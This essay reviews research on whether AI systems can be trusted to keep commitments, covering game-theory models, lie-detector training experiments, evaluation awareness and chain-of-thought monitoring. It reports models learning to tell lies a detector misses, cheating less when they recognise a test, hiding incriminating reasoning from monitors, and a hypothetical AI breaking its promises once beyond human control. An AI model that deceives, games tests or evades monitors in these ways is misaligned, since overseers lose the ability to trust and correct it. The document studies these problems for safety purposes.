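People wrote the programs in these studies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked whether language models can read and write such programs themselves. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 percent of the time when the experimenters hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code.

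In the second experiment, pairs of agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing ten rounds. The agents then saw each other's programs and rewrote their own, for ten versions in all. The experimenters ran every pairing ten times. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

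The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit others, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception lost moderate amounts to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate selection among the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the non-deceptive and the deceptive type could be stable. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff replaced the other two types.

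These results provide little evidence about whether visible code produces cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy works in a repeated game even if the players can't read each other's code, so a better test would use a game played only once.

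Learning to cooperate may also be harder than writing a cooperative program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by A. Hutter in which agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate, even though they were transparent to each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that program equilibrium assumes rational designers choose the programs, and does not explain how an agent could learn such behaviour itself.

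### Threats that programs can support

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Any outcome the players can reach is an equilibrium if it gives each of them at least the amount the others could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma with Frank's payoffs, that amount is 2. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates with Bob's, while Bob's defects against hers two times in five. She averages 2.4 and he averages 4.8. If she submits any other program, his always defects and she earns at most 2, so she has no reason to switch. The same arrangement with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, as is mutual defection.

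In the ultimatum game, each player can leave the other with nothing, so programs can support any division of the 4 euros. If the responder submits a program that refuses anything below 3 and the proposer submits one that never offers more than 1, both players get nothing, even though both programs are readable. Simulation narrows the range of outcomes somewhat. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that when simulating programs randomise independently, the punishment for a deviation comes one step late, so each player must receive enough that exploiting the delay isn't worthwhile.

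Selection can sometimes determine which equilibrium a population reaches. When Duclaux and colleagues let their eight programs read each other fully, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. But mutual cooperation is an obvious compromise in the prisoner's dilemma, and many games have no such compromise. Barasz and colleagues say that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining or coordination problems but do not solve those problems.

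Cooperation between programs can also harm others. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems that check each other's work on behalf of people, where cooperating would mean covering for each other.

### Source code and neural networks

A developer has complete access to a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Tennenholtz's test would work on them because it only checks whether two files match, but any further training would change the file, so the two would no longer match.

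FairBot needs a proof of what the network will do, and access to its weights doesn't provide one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast opaque weights with code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to connect their toy programs with large neural networks. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network. Program equilibrium also requires both sides to be readable, and a person who offers an AI a deal has no source code to show it.

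A developer can run the network instead of proving anything about it, as Oesterheld's program simulates its opponent. That program gives the simulated opponent the same input that the real one receives, so the two behave alike apart from chance. But a developer's tests may differ from real use in ways that the network can detect. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters opportunism only if the tested program can't tell the tests from the real interaction. Otherwise it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real interaction.

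## Does AI training make dispositions visible? The arguments, 2022 to 2026

Developers train AI systems by gradient descent. They run a neural network on a task, score its output, and calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the score. They then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat the process many times. Like natural selection, this process strengthens whatever brings high scores, whether or not the developers wanted it. In the models of commitment, selection favours sincere trustees only if others can read their disposition and treat them better for it. To predict whether training favours sincerity, we therefore need to know who reads the network's disposition and how that reading affects its score.

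### Who plays the trustor?

At least four parties have to decide whether to rely on a network:

| Trustor | What the trustor sees | Does being trusted raise the score? | Would undetected betrayal raise it more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader who scores each answer | The answer, and sometimes the reasoning written before it | Yes | Yes, if a false answer passes for a better one |
| Another agent in a training game | Messages and past moves | Yes | Yes |
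| Developer choosing which version to release | Test results and weights | No, but only trusted versions stay in use | No, because training has ended |
| User after release | The conversation | Only if developers train on users' ratings | Only if developers train on users' ratings |

In the trust game, sincere trustees take over when observability exceeds 1 − R/T, where R is what a trustee earns by honouring trust and T is what they earn by betraying it. If R is 2 euros and T is 6 euros, the threshold is 2/3.

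The same threshold can apply to a grader. Suppose a network has failed to solve a programming task. Admitting failure scores 1 point, and falsely claiming success scores 3 if the grader believes it and 0 otherwise. Honesty then scores higher on average only if graders catch more than two thirds of false claims. If an admission scores 0, as under simple pass-or-fail marking, even perfect detection only makes the two equal. Because graders judge the answer rather than the disposition behind it, a network that is honest only about things they can check scores at least as well as one that is honest about everything.

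The network might instead play the trust game against another agent during training. Suppose it returns the 4 euros with probability q, and a partner who can read q sends the money with that same probability. The network then earns q(6 − 4q) euros on average. Selection among whole networks would favour a q of 3/4, which earns an average of 2.25 euros.

But policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, would push q down to zero. They evaluate each choice given the situation in which the network made it. Once the network has received the money, keeping it scores 6 and returning it scores 2, so each update makes keeping it more likely. The updates don't account for q's effect on the partner's willingness to send money, so q falls even if the partner can observe it perfectly. If the partner instead responds to something the network produces, such as a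 promise, the updates reinforce the promise whether or not the network keeps it.

The developer's choice of which version to release works differently, because betrayal after release can't raise a score if training has ended. In terms of the score, R therefore equals T and the threshold is zero, so any ability to recognise sincere versions helps them get chosen. However, this selection is weak. The developer makes a single choice when picking the best of ten versions, while training makes a great many adjustments. The developer also can't choose a sincere version if all ten are opportunists.

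Suppose two networks give identical outputs throughout training, one because it is sincere and the other because it is waiting for an opportunity that never comes. They receive the same score at every step, so we can't distinguish them by their scores. The theorems about hidden preferences similarly showed that selection restricts what agents do but not why they do it. But an opportunist that never cheats during training also gains no advantage over a sincere network. The network's final disposition then depends on other things, such as how it started and which disposition gradient descent reaches more easily.

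### Would an AI keep its promise?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people should not make certain deals with AIs. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. People let it become far more capable than they are in exchange for its promise to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break its promise, because it would probably have no sense of honour and would have no practical reason to keep its word once people could no longer punish it.

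Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour by reputation. People who keep promises get more deals later, but natural selection could not easily find genes for keeping only the promises that affect one's reputation. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve. They doubt that gradient descent would take the same shortcut. They add that human honour is patchy. Cultures differ on whether people must keep deals with strangers, and European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans when the tribes could no longer resist.

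Frank thought honour benefits people because others can read it directly. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, honour that does nothing for one's reputation is a by-product of crude selection, and a more precise process would remove it. If Frank is right, a more precise process would keep honour wherever partners can read it, though perhaps through something unlike guilt. We would then need to know how readable AIs are, and it would matter less how closely their training resembles human evolution. The broken treaties fit both accounts, since the tribes could neither punish the colonists nor easily read their intentions. The weak results of experiments with strangers count against Frank's account as a full explanation of human honour, but they don't show what selection would do if agents were easier to read.

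Frank's account would not make the deal work, however, because people would still have to recognise the AI's disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't distinguish an AI that would keep its word after becoming far more capable from one that is lying or mistaken about itself. They compare the problem to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. You should buy if more than 80 percent of the cars on offer work. But if the sellers can tell that you know nothing about cars, they will offer you the broken ones, however many working cars they have. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would be like a seller who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

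We can treat their deal as a trust game in which the AI gets half of the universe if it keeps its promise and all of it otherwise. If people release every AI they can't read, an AI does better by being honourable only if they can read it more than half of the time. If they never release an AI they can't read, being honourable is better if they have any chance of reading it. So the result depends on what people do when they can't read an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence must not be able to look back and conclude that people would have released any AI, whether or not it would help them.

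Competition makes such caution difficult. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes says he would be pessimistic even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because of competition and coordination problems. A developer in a race may release a system whose dispositions nobody has been able to identify.

A correct reading of an AI's disposition can go out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has made them talk like honourable people and this "mask" still has a lot of control over what they do. They would treat a much more capable version as a different person, and compare its position to that of an adult who made a promise at age four. This raises MacIntosh's question of whether a constrained maximizer's disposition is permanent. If nine in ten of the AIs that pass an inspection are sincere,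 but only half of those keep their disposition as they develop, 45 percent of the AIs that passed will keep their promises.

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could make binding deals with each other. Their institute helped develop FairBot, a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. But such deals require each side to understand how the other makes decisions, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people could understand a superintelligence that well.

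### Is there a substitute for kindness?

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares had already considered a view close to Frank's, that an AI growing up among other agents might come to care about them, much as people do. Its supporters can point out that people detect both cheats and those who want a deal but don't care about the other side, and that both groups do less well. Soares rejects this view for several reasons.

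One objection is that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but an agent could form them without it, by having a record of honesty, being easy for others to understand, or merging with its allies. This is a good objection if we hope agents will be kind, but a weaker one if we only want them to keep promises. A record of honesty stops protecting partners at the last deal. Being easy to understand helps an agent only if others can see a commitment that will make it keep its word, because they wouldn't send money to an agent they could see was an opportunist.

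Soares also argues that human kindness depends on many accidental details, such as how long people stay patient and which kinds of cheating they notice. People may feel empathy because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. An AI might have separate machinery for each, and so fail to develop empathy under the same incentives. Promise-keeping seems to depend on fewer such details, although someone must still interpret what a promise requires in situations nobody foresaw.

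His last objection is that an AI might reflect on its own motives, decide that its abstract reasoning about game theory is correct, and replace its kindness with other tools that work as well. Partners would then have to work out both what the AI's motives are now and how it will resolve conflicts between them.

One critic of Soares's *Niceness is unnatural*, a commenter who had reviewed work on shard theory (a theory of how training forms an agent's values), agreed that kindness won't arise by default. But the commenter thought kindness might still have an "attractor basin", a range of starting points from which training would lead to it.

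Human niceness may also have causes other than reading dispositions. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* credits it mainly to repeated dealings and to similar individuals tending to interact with each other, an explanation developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The commenter doubts that this carries over to powerful AIs, which have little reason to treat their choices as linked to ours. Copies of the same network do interact with each other, so this process could support cooperation between AIs without extending it to people. It would not make an AI keep promises, since being matched with a similar partner doesn't give a trustee a reason to return the money.

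### Inspecting and testing a network

Developers know much more about a network than people know about each other's minds. They can read and change every weight, and rerun the network from the same starting point. Byrnes was replying to an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who considered such networks "white boxes" that developers can see into, unlike the "black box" of another person's brain.

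Access to the weights makes high observability possible, but a developer who cannot interpret them may know less about the network's honesty than a person knows about an old friend's.

Repeated tests can reveal a disposition without anyone having to interpret the weights. Suppose a network behaves opportunistically in one staged temptation out of a hundred. If the trials are independent, testers have about a two in three chance of catching it at least once in 110 trials, and a 95 percent chance in 300. People could not test one another this way, because they would have to stage that many temptations for someone who forgot each one before facing the next.

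These figures hold only if the network can't tell a staged temptation from a real one. If it can, more trials don't help, because the network will pass them all, like the trustee who returns money only to trustors who have read him. Developers may also find it hard to stage the temptations that matter most. For example, a staged chance to escape human control permanently would have to convince a system that may know a great deal about how people run such tests.

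Visibility also depends on how developers use what they find. If they lower the score of any network whose internals look deceptive, training rewards changes that hide deception as well as changes that remove it. Selection could weaken the link between a cheat's feelings and his facial expression in the same way. Developers can instead use their instruments only to decide what to release. Training then doesn't directly reward hiding deception from them, but if every version fails the inspection, the developers have to change the training. If they keep adjusting it until a version passes, they may end up with one whose deception the instruments can't detect.

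### Rewarding honesty directly

Evolution could favour honesty only when honesty led to more descendants, and only by changing the genes that build a brain, which then learns during its own life. Trainers can change the network directly and can score honesty higher than betrayal. If that makes R larger than T, the threshold is below zero, and sincerity has the advantage even if nobody can read dispositions.

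But trainers can reward honesty only where they can recognise it. Suppose graders mark a network's answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 50 of them. An honest network that knows all the answers gets 950 marks, while one that tells the graders what they believe gets 1,000. The two networks give the same answers to the other 950 questions. Better graders reduce the difference, but the second network keeps some advantage as long as the graders make any mistakes. Giving more marks for each honest answer doesn't help, because graders give the same marks to false answers that they believe are honest.

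Soares expects a wider failure, in which trained minds come to care about various things that went along with the training signal, rather than what the trainers wanted. He argues this in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people ended up with complicated tastes in food, such as liking ice cream when it is frozen but not when it has melted. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same prediction about training an AI to keep deals. They say that even if the training worked, the resulting preference would lead to strange and unhelpful behaviour once the AI became a superintelligence.

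The comparison with evolution has limits. People learn to like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward that evolved for other foods, before ice cream existed. AI trainers, unlike evolution, can notice a bad habit and stop rewarding it within days. But this works only on habits that show during training, so trainers can't correct an AI that will break its promises only when nobody can stop it.

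### Learning from people who feel guilt

Language models begin by learning to predict text, much of it written by people who feel guilty, keep promises and get angry at cheats. Training doesn't have to repeat the evolutionary history that produced these traits, because a network may learn from millions of descriptions how an honest person behaves and why.

In the evolutionary models' terms, training on human text changes the starting point but not the threshold. The starting point can decide the outcome, as it did for Gauthier's constrained maximizers. If later training never rewards betrayal, a network that begins with an honest disposition may well keep it, because no update pushes against it. But if betrayal raises the score, an honest start may only delay the decline of honesty, as it did in the trust game when trustors could not tell trustees apart.

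Human text also contains the words of swindlers, and a network that predicts it well learns to produce those too. An honest manner in conversation is weak evidence of an honest disposition, because the same training teaches the network how honest people sound and how liars imitate them. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about the mask applies even if the mask is sincere. A network might mean what it says while the character it learned from people controls its behaviour, and act differently once something else takes control.

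### Searching for an honourable AI

In *Honorable AI*, which had appeared by December 2025, Kaarel Hänni proposes a deal of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. People would look for an AI that is about as capable as a person, could quickly make itself much more capable, and would keep its promises even in extreme situations. They would ask it to prevent anyone, for 1,000 years, from building artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), while otherwise affecting human life as little as possible. In exchange, it could have half of the universe, and people would have the other half. If it promised, they would let it act in the world.

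Dishonourable AIs would make the same promise, as Hänni acknowledges, so the promise can't show which AIs are honourable. It gives an honourable AI, which might otherwise do little for people, a reason to help them. People would have to exclude the dishonourable candidates before making the offer.

Hänni thinks someone is honourable in this sense if they never lie and can turn themselves into someone who will carry out a future act. If such a person is offered the deal and prefers it to no deal, they bind themselves to it and then truthfully say yes. Hänni believes some people could do this, but in the comments he doubts that he could make the promise himself. He isn't confident enough that he would keep it, though he might be after ten years of practice.

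To find an honourable AI, people might simulate many evolving civilisations and read what their inhabitants write, for example about Parfit's hitchhiker. They would also check whether candidates had kept their promises, and reject any whose honesty was unclear. Hänni guesses that at least one in ten billion human-level creatures produced by evolution would be honourable enough. One commenter put the share between one in a thousand and one in ten million, because many intelligent species may have evolved with better access to each other's minds than people have. The commenter's reasoning applies Frank's argument to other species. Nobody has evidence for either figure.

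Such a search needs a far more accurate test than the trust game does. Suppose one candidate in a million is honourable and the test recognises half of the honourable ones. For a candidate who passes to have an even chance of being honourable, the test must wrongly pass no more than one dishonourable candidate in two million. A test that wrongly passed a third of dishonourable candidates would pass more than 600,000 of them for every honourable one. Observability of 2/3 is enough to hold off opportunists in the trust game because selection acts over many dealings, whereas people conducting this search have to make the right choice once.

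Another commenter thought this kind of accuracy might be easier to reach with AIs than with people. A person's essay about honour in strange situations may be weak evidence of what they would do in one. But testers could collect an AI's other claims about how it would act in strange situations, put it in those situations thousands of times with no memory of earlier trials, and measure how often it acts as it said it would. If it nearly always does, its claim to be honourable is better evidence that it would act honourably. The AI might still describe itself accurately on everything except the promise that matters.

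Hänni thinks it is harder to produce even one honourable AI than to recognise one. He mostly doesn't expect to train honour directly. If an AI became capable through practice on mathematics and programming, and trainers then rewarded it for passing tests of integrity, he thinks it might look honourable but would almost certainly not be honourable when it counts. He also doesn't think any company could carry out his plan during a race, and would prefer a ban on building such systems.

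### Honour towards those who can't read you

A commenter called TsviBT questioned whether Hänni's kind of honour is natural for a more capable mind, since such a mind would gain more by being honest only with those who can tell whether it is honest. The hitchhiker has a reason to pay because the driver can read him, but people aren't good at predicting what an alien mind will do.

The trust game supports TsviBT's point about advantage, since a trustee earns more by keeping only the promises he made to trustors who have read his disposition than by keeping all of them. To do this, he must know which trustors have read it, and a mind much more capable than its partners might often know that.

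Hänni replied that an agent benefits from offers by those who can't read it, so it would want to announce truthfully that it will treat them honourably too. It could lie, but agents who lie about their policies find it difficult to think and plan together. He changed the hitchhiker story to show how ordinary listeners might benefit from this honesty. In his version, the driver has no special skill at reading faces, but he uses a microphone to hear from far away as the hitchhiker talks honestly to himself about what he would do. Similarly, people could listen to the internal discussions of a simulated civilisation.

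TsviBT was not convinced, arguing that when agents who resemble each other sincerely praise honour in general, this is only weak evidence of how they would treat anyone else. TsviBT would generally keep commitments to people, because of values rather than any theory of rational choice, but thought it would probably be right to break a promise to aliens who eat babies.

Hänni's reply explains why agents would be honest with their peers, but the peers may not care how an agent treats outsiders. An agent could tell them that it would cheat anyone who can't read it, and they could still go on planning together. Honest discussion therefore doesn't make agents honourable towards outsiders. It could still let an eavesdropper find out which agents are honourable, provided the agents don't know anyone is listening.

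Hänni accepts that the simulated agents have a reason to fake honour if they suspect that people are searching for honourable candidates. Keeping them ignorant of the human world might prevent this, but it might also make them less capable and harder for people to understand. A language model can't be kept ignorant like this, because it gets its abilities from human writing. The writing that may give it a start towards honour also includes accounts of people testing AIs for honesty, often with details of the tests.

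## What happens when training rewards apparent honesty? Results of 2025 and 2026

Training that rewards a network for looking honest could make it honest or teach it to imitate honesty. Researchers tested this on language models in 2025 by putting a lie detector into the training. The models became honest if the detector missed few lies, or if the training kept them from finding the kinds of lie the detector missed. Otherwise they learned to lie undetected.

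### A lie detector in the training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, imagined a developer who uses two kinds of labeller to compare a network's answers and choose the better one. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it. Expensive labellers notice every lie and prefer the truth, but the developer can't afford to show them every answer, so a lie detector can pick out suspicious ones for them to review.

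Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question about it, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicts the information. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

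The detector measured activity in a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 while the model processed an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 percent of the examples and used it to score the rest. A truthful answer received 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. Simulated labellers then compared the two answers in each example and usually chose the one with more points. They preferred an undetected lie to a truthful answer about 73 percent of the time.

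Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on these choices. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the network learns from the fixed pairs of answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict the labellers' choices. GRPO therefore lets a network discover kinds of answer that were not in the fixed pairs.

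The table gives results for three of the trained networks. Its third column shows the average points for a lie in the examples, compared with 1 point for the truth:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the examples | Average points for a lie | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from mostly honest to mostly deceptive networks was abrupt and came when the detector caught between 60 and 75 percent of lies, depending on the reward model. Networks trained with DPO lied in less than a quarter of their answers at realistic levels of detection, and they lied gradually more as detection got worse.

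### Why lying survived above the threshold

In the trust game, where a detected opportunist gets 0, sincere trustees take over when observability exceeds 1 − R/T. A detected liar gets −1 here, so we add 1 to every score before using the formula. The truth (R) is then worth 2 and a missed lie (T) 3, which gives a threshold of 1 − 2/3, or one third. The original scores give the same result. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a lie averages 2 − 3d points, which is less than the 1 point for the truth when d is above one third.

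By this calculation, the network in the top row should have become honest, since the detector caught 57 percent of lies. But that figure is an average over the lies in the examples, and a network can change which lies it tells. A lie that always escapes is worth 2 points however many others the detector catches. The earlier models left out this kind of learning. In the trust game, every opportunist had the same chance of being read, and in the scrutiny-and-faking calculation, a check always exposed a mimic. Under GRPO, the network can practise against the detector and learn which lies it misses.

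The trust game also predicts a lasting mixture of types below its threshold, because trustors grow warier when opportunists spread. In this experiment the detector and the points stayed the same however often the network lied, so nothing pushed it back towards honesty. This may be why GRPO produced an abrupt switch.

Another difference is that the detector always measured activity in the original model as that model processed the text, never in the network being trained, so a network could fool it only through its wording. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a network would learn to disguise its own internal activity if developers rewarded it when that activity looked honest.

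### Why some of the networks stayed honest

Even with the best detector, an undetected lie always earned more reward than the truth. As Cundy and Gleave point out, their procedure therefore never removes the incentive to lie. The networks that stayed honest apparently did so because they failed to find lies that would escape detection, or because something else kept them from lying.

A good detector misses few lies, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn what missed lies look like. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a more precise reward model, which learned from the actual points instead of the labellers' choices. The networks then became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75 percent of lies, compared with about 60 percent before. The precise reward model recognised 35 percent of missed lies when the detector caught 88 percent of all lies, and 55 percent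 when it caught 70 percent. As detection fell from 88 to 70 percent, the networks went from lying in about a quarter of answers to lying in about 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement alone can explain such a large jump.

GRPO also penalises a network for moving away from the model it started as. Training maximises R − βD, where R is the reward, D measures how far the network's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, lying fell towards zero as β increased, but when β was below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies, and the answers became increasingly formulaic. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 percent of lies.

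A small change in β can have a large effect. If training finds the best trade-off, it multiplies the odds of telling a lie rather than the truth by e^(g/β), where g is the extra reward for the lie. Suppose g is 1 and the starting model tells one such lie for every million truthful answers. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the network tells the lie about 2 percent of the time. At 0.05, it multiplies them by about 485 million, and the network tells the lie almost every time. These figures illustrate the effect but don't predict its size, because the experiment's rewards were only a reward model's estimates.

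This kind of honesty depends on the model being fairly honest to begin with. Llama's developers had trained it to be honest before the experiment, though it still lied in 22 percent of its answers, typically when the background information encouraged lying or the lie was harmless. Cundy and Gleave warn that a model without such training might behave differently.

In the experiment, size had no clear effect among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all of which became mostly honest when the detector caught over 90 percent of lies. Larger models are easier to read, but they may also need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. Developers of recent reasoning models also use weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. The experiment used a single set of examples, in which every lie plainly contradicted information given to the model.

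A stricter lie detector can also backfire. This detector had to flag over 10 percent of truthful answers to catch more than 99 percent of lies. These false flags did no harm when expensive labellers reviewed every flagged answer. In a preliminary experiment without that review, flagged truthful answers lost points, and lying increased again at the highest levels of detection.

### Honesty where nobody can check

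Cundy and Gleave could train their detector on labelled examples of the kind of lie it would later have to catch. Developers most need honesty where they have no such labels, for example when a network has information about its own goals that they lack. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite*, tested methods for this situation at the AI company Anthropic. They counted a statement as a lie if the model that made it believed it was false.

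The researchers used five settings in which models often lie. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the information for something harmful, although it otherwise answers the same questions correctly. In another, they had trained a model to follow encrypted instructions and to deny knowing about them. They allowed no training on examples from the five settings, so any improvement had to carry over from unrelated material.

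The best training method taught models to answer honestly even when the user's request encouraged deception. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65 percent. Rewarding honesty where people can check it therefore makes models somewhat more honest where people can't, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest even with the prompt. These models were hard cases because the researchers had either chosen them for their lying or trained them to lie.

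Lie detection improved less. Wang and colleagues measured it by the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful statement. Guessing would score 50 percent. Asking a model whether its own statements were true scored 82 percent, and asking a version trained for honesty scored 88 percent. More complicated methods, including reading the model's internal activity, did worse.

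A score of 88 percent is too low for the kind of training that Cundy and Gleave studied. If suspicion scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, a detector scoring 88 percent catches only about a quarter of lies when it wrongly flags 1 percent of truthful statements. To catch 90 percent of lies, it would have to wrongly flag about 35 percent of truthful statements. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 91 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of truthful statements.

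Even graders who never make a mistake can't guarantee that training produces an honest AI. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they have to judge answers about sunshine from the same reports. One possible AI says what it believes about the sunshine, and another says whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the developers judge correctly throughout training, the two AIs give the same answers and earn the same scores. Their answers differ later, when the AI knows better than the developers.

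Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI. They don't show how likely training is to produce the other one, and training could still favour honesty if it were easier to learn. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that look inside the network.

### Models that recognise tests

Repeated tests can reveal an opportunist only if it can't tell them from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that each generation of its models has become better at recognising tests. The models detect inconsistent replies from their tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction.

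In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real programming work. In 57 to 84 percent of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5 to 24 percent of real cases. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

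The explanation may be that the models guessed what the test was measuring. When they guessed correctly, they respected the warning 61 percent of the time. When they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, they respected the warning only 23 percent of the time, perhaps because they took it for a trick. We would expect this behaviour from a network that had learned in training to work out what graders want. But confusing cases could have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures, and Hsu and Arnesen say they could only roughly match tests to real cases.

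peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a case that fits the usual worry better. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated 7 percent of the time. The same sentence hardly changed the behaviour of the previous version, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it.

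Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a wider set of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with weak marking. peralice estimates that it lies and exploits weak marking about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated about three times as often in the traps. If so, the trap results overstate how much its honesty improved. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

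### Checking with a reading or training on it

People can use a reading of a network as a check, to decide whether to rely on the network, or as a reward in training, which changes the network. Suppose half of a developer's candidate networks are sincere and half are opportunists, and a detector flags 90 percent of the opportunists and none of the sincere networks. About 91 percent of the candidates that pass are then sincere. If the developer instead trains every candidate until it passes, some opportunists may become sincere, but others may only learn to look sincere. In the worst case, every opportunist only learns to look sincere, and just half of the candidates that pass are sincere.

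The same choice arises with the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A model that writes down a plan to cheat is easy to catch. In 2025 OpenAI warned that if training penalises such plans, models can learn to hide them and keep cheating. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. The graders can then reward only the answer or action, and monitors can still read the reasoning.

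However, a reading can become less informative even if nobody rewards it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Only six months earlier, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning.

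OpenAI says that its concern rests largely on tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. That could be a real improvement, but if the monitors relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the difference could come from Astra revealing less.

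In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026) identify several causes of such a decline. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over its reasoning. Models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing anything down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Control over reasoning and the ability to solve problems without writing are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the results suggest that monitoring will get harder as models improve.

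Developers can also mix up the two uses by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training on a model's reasoning or internal activity makes it much less useful for monitoring. It adds that training a model not to cheat in traps may teach it to recognise traps, which would also make them less useful as checks.

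Some checks may still work after similar ones have been used in training. The answers from Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive network stayed below the detector's alarm threshold, but many still scored as more suspicious than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping some monitors out of training.

OpenAI now monitors its models' internal activity during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's activity at every word or word fragment and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This monitoring could indirectly reward a model for looking innocent if developers kept changing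 the training until the alerts stopped, but it doesn't do so directly.

Outsiders have had little chance to check how well developers keep the two uses apart. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let a team from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, work inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish its findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.
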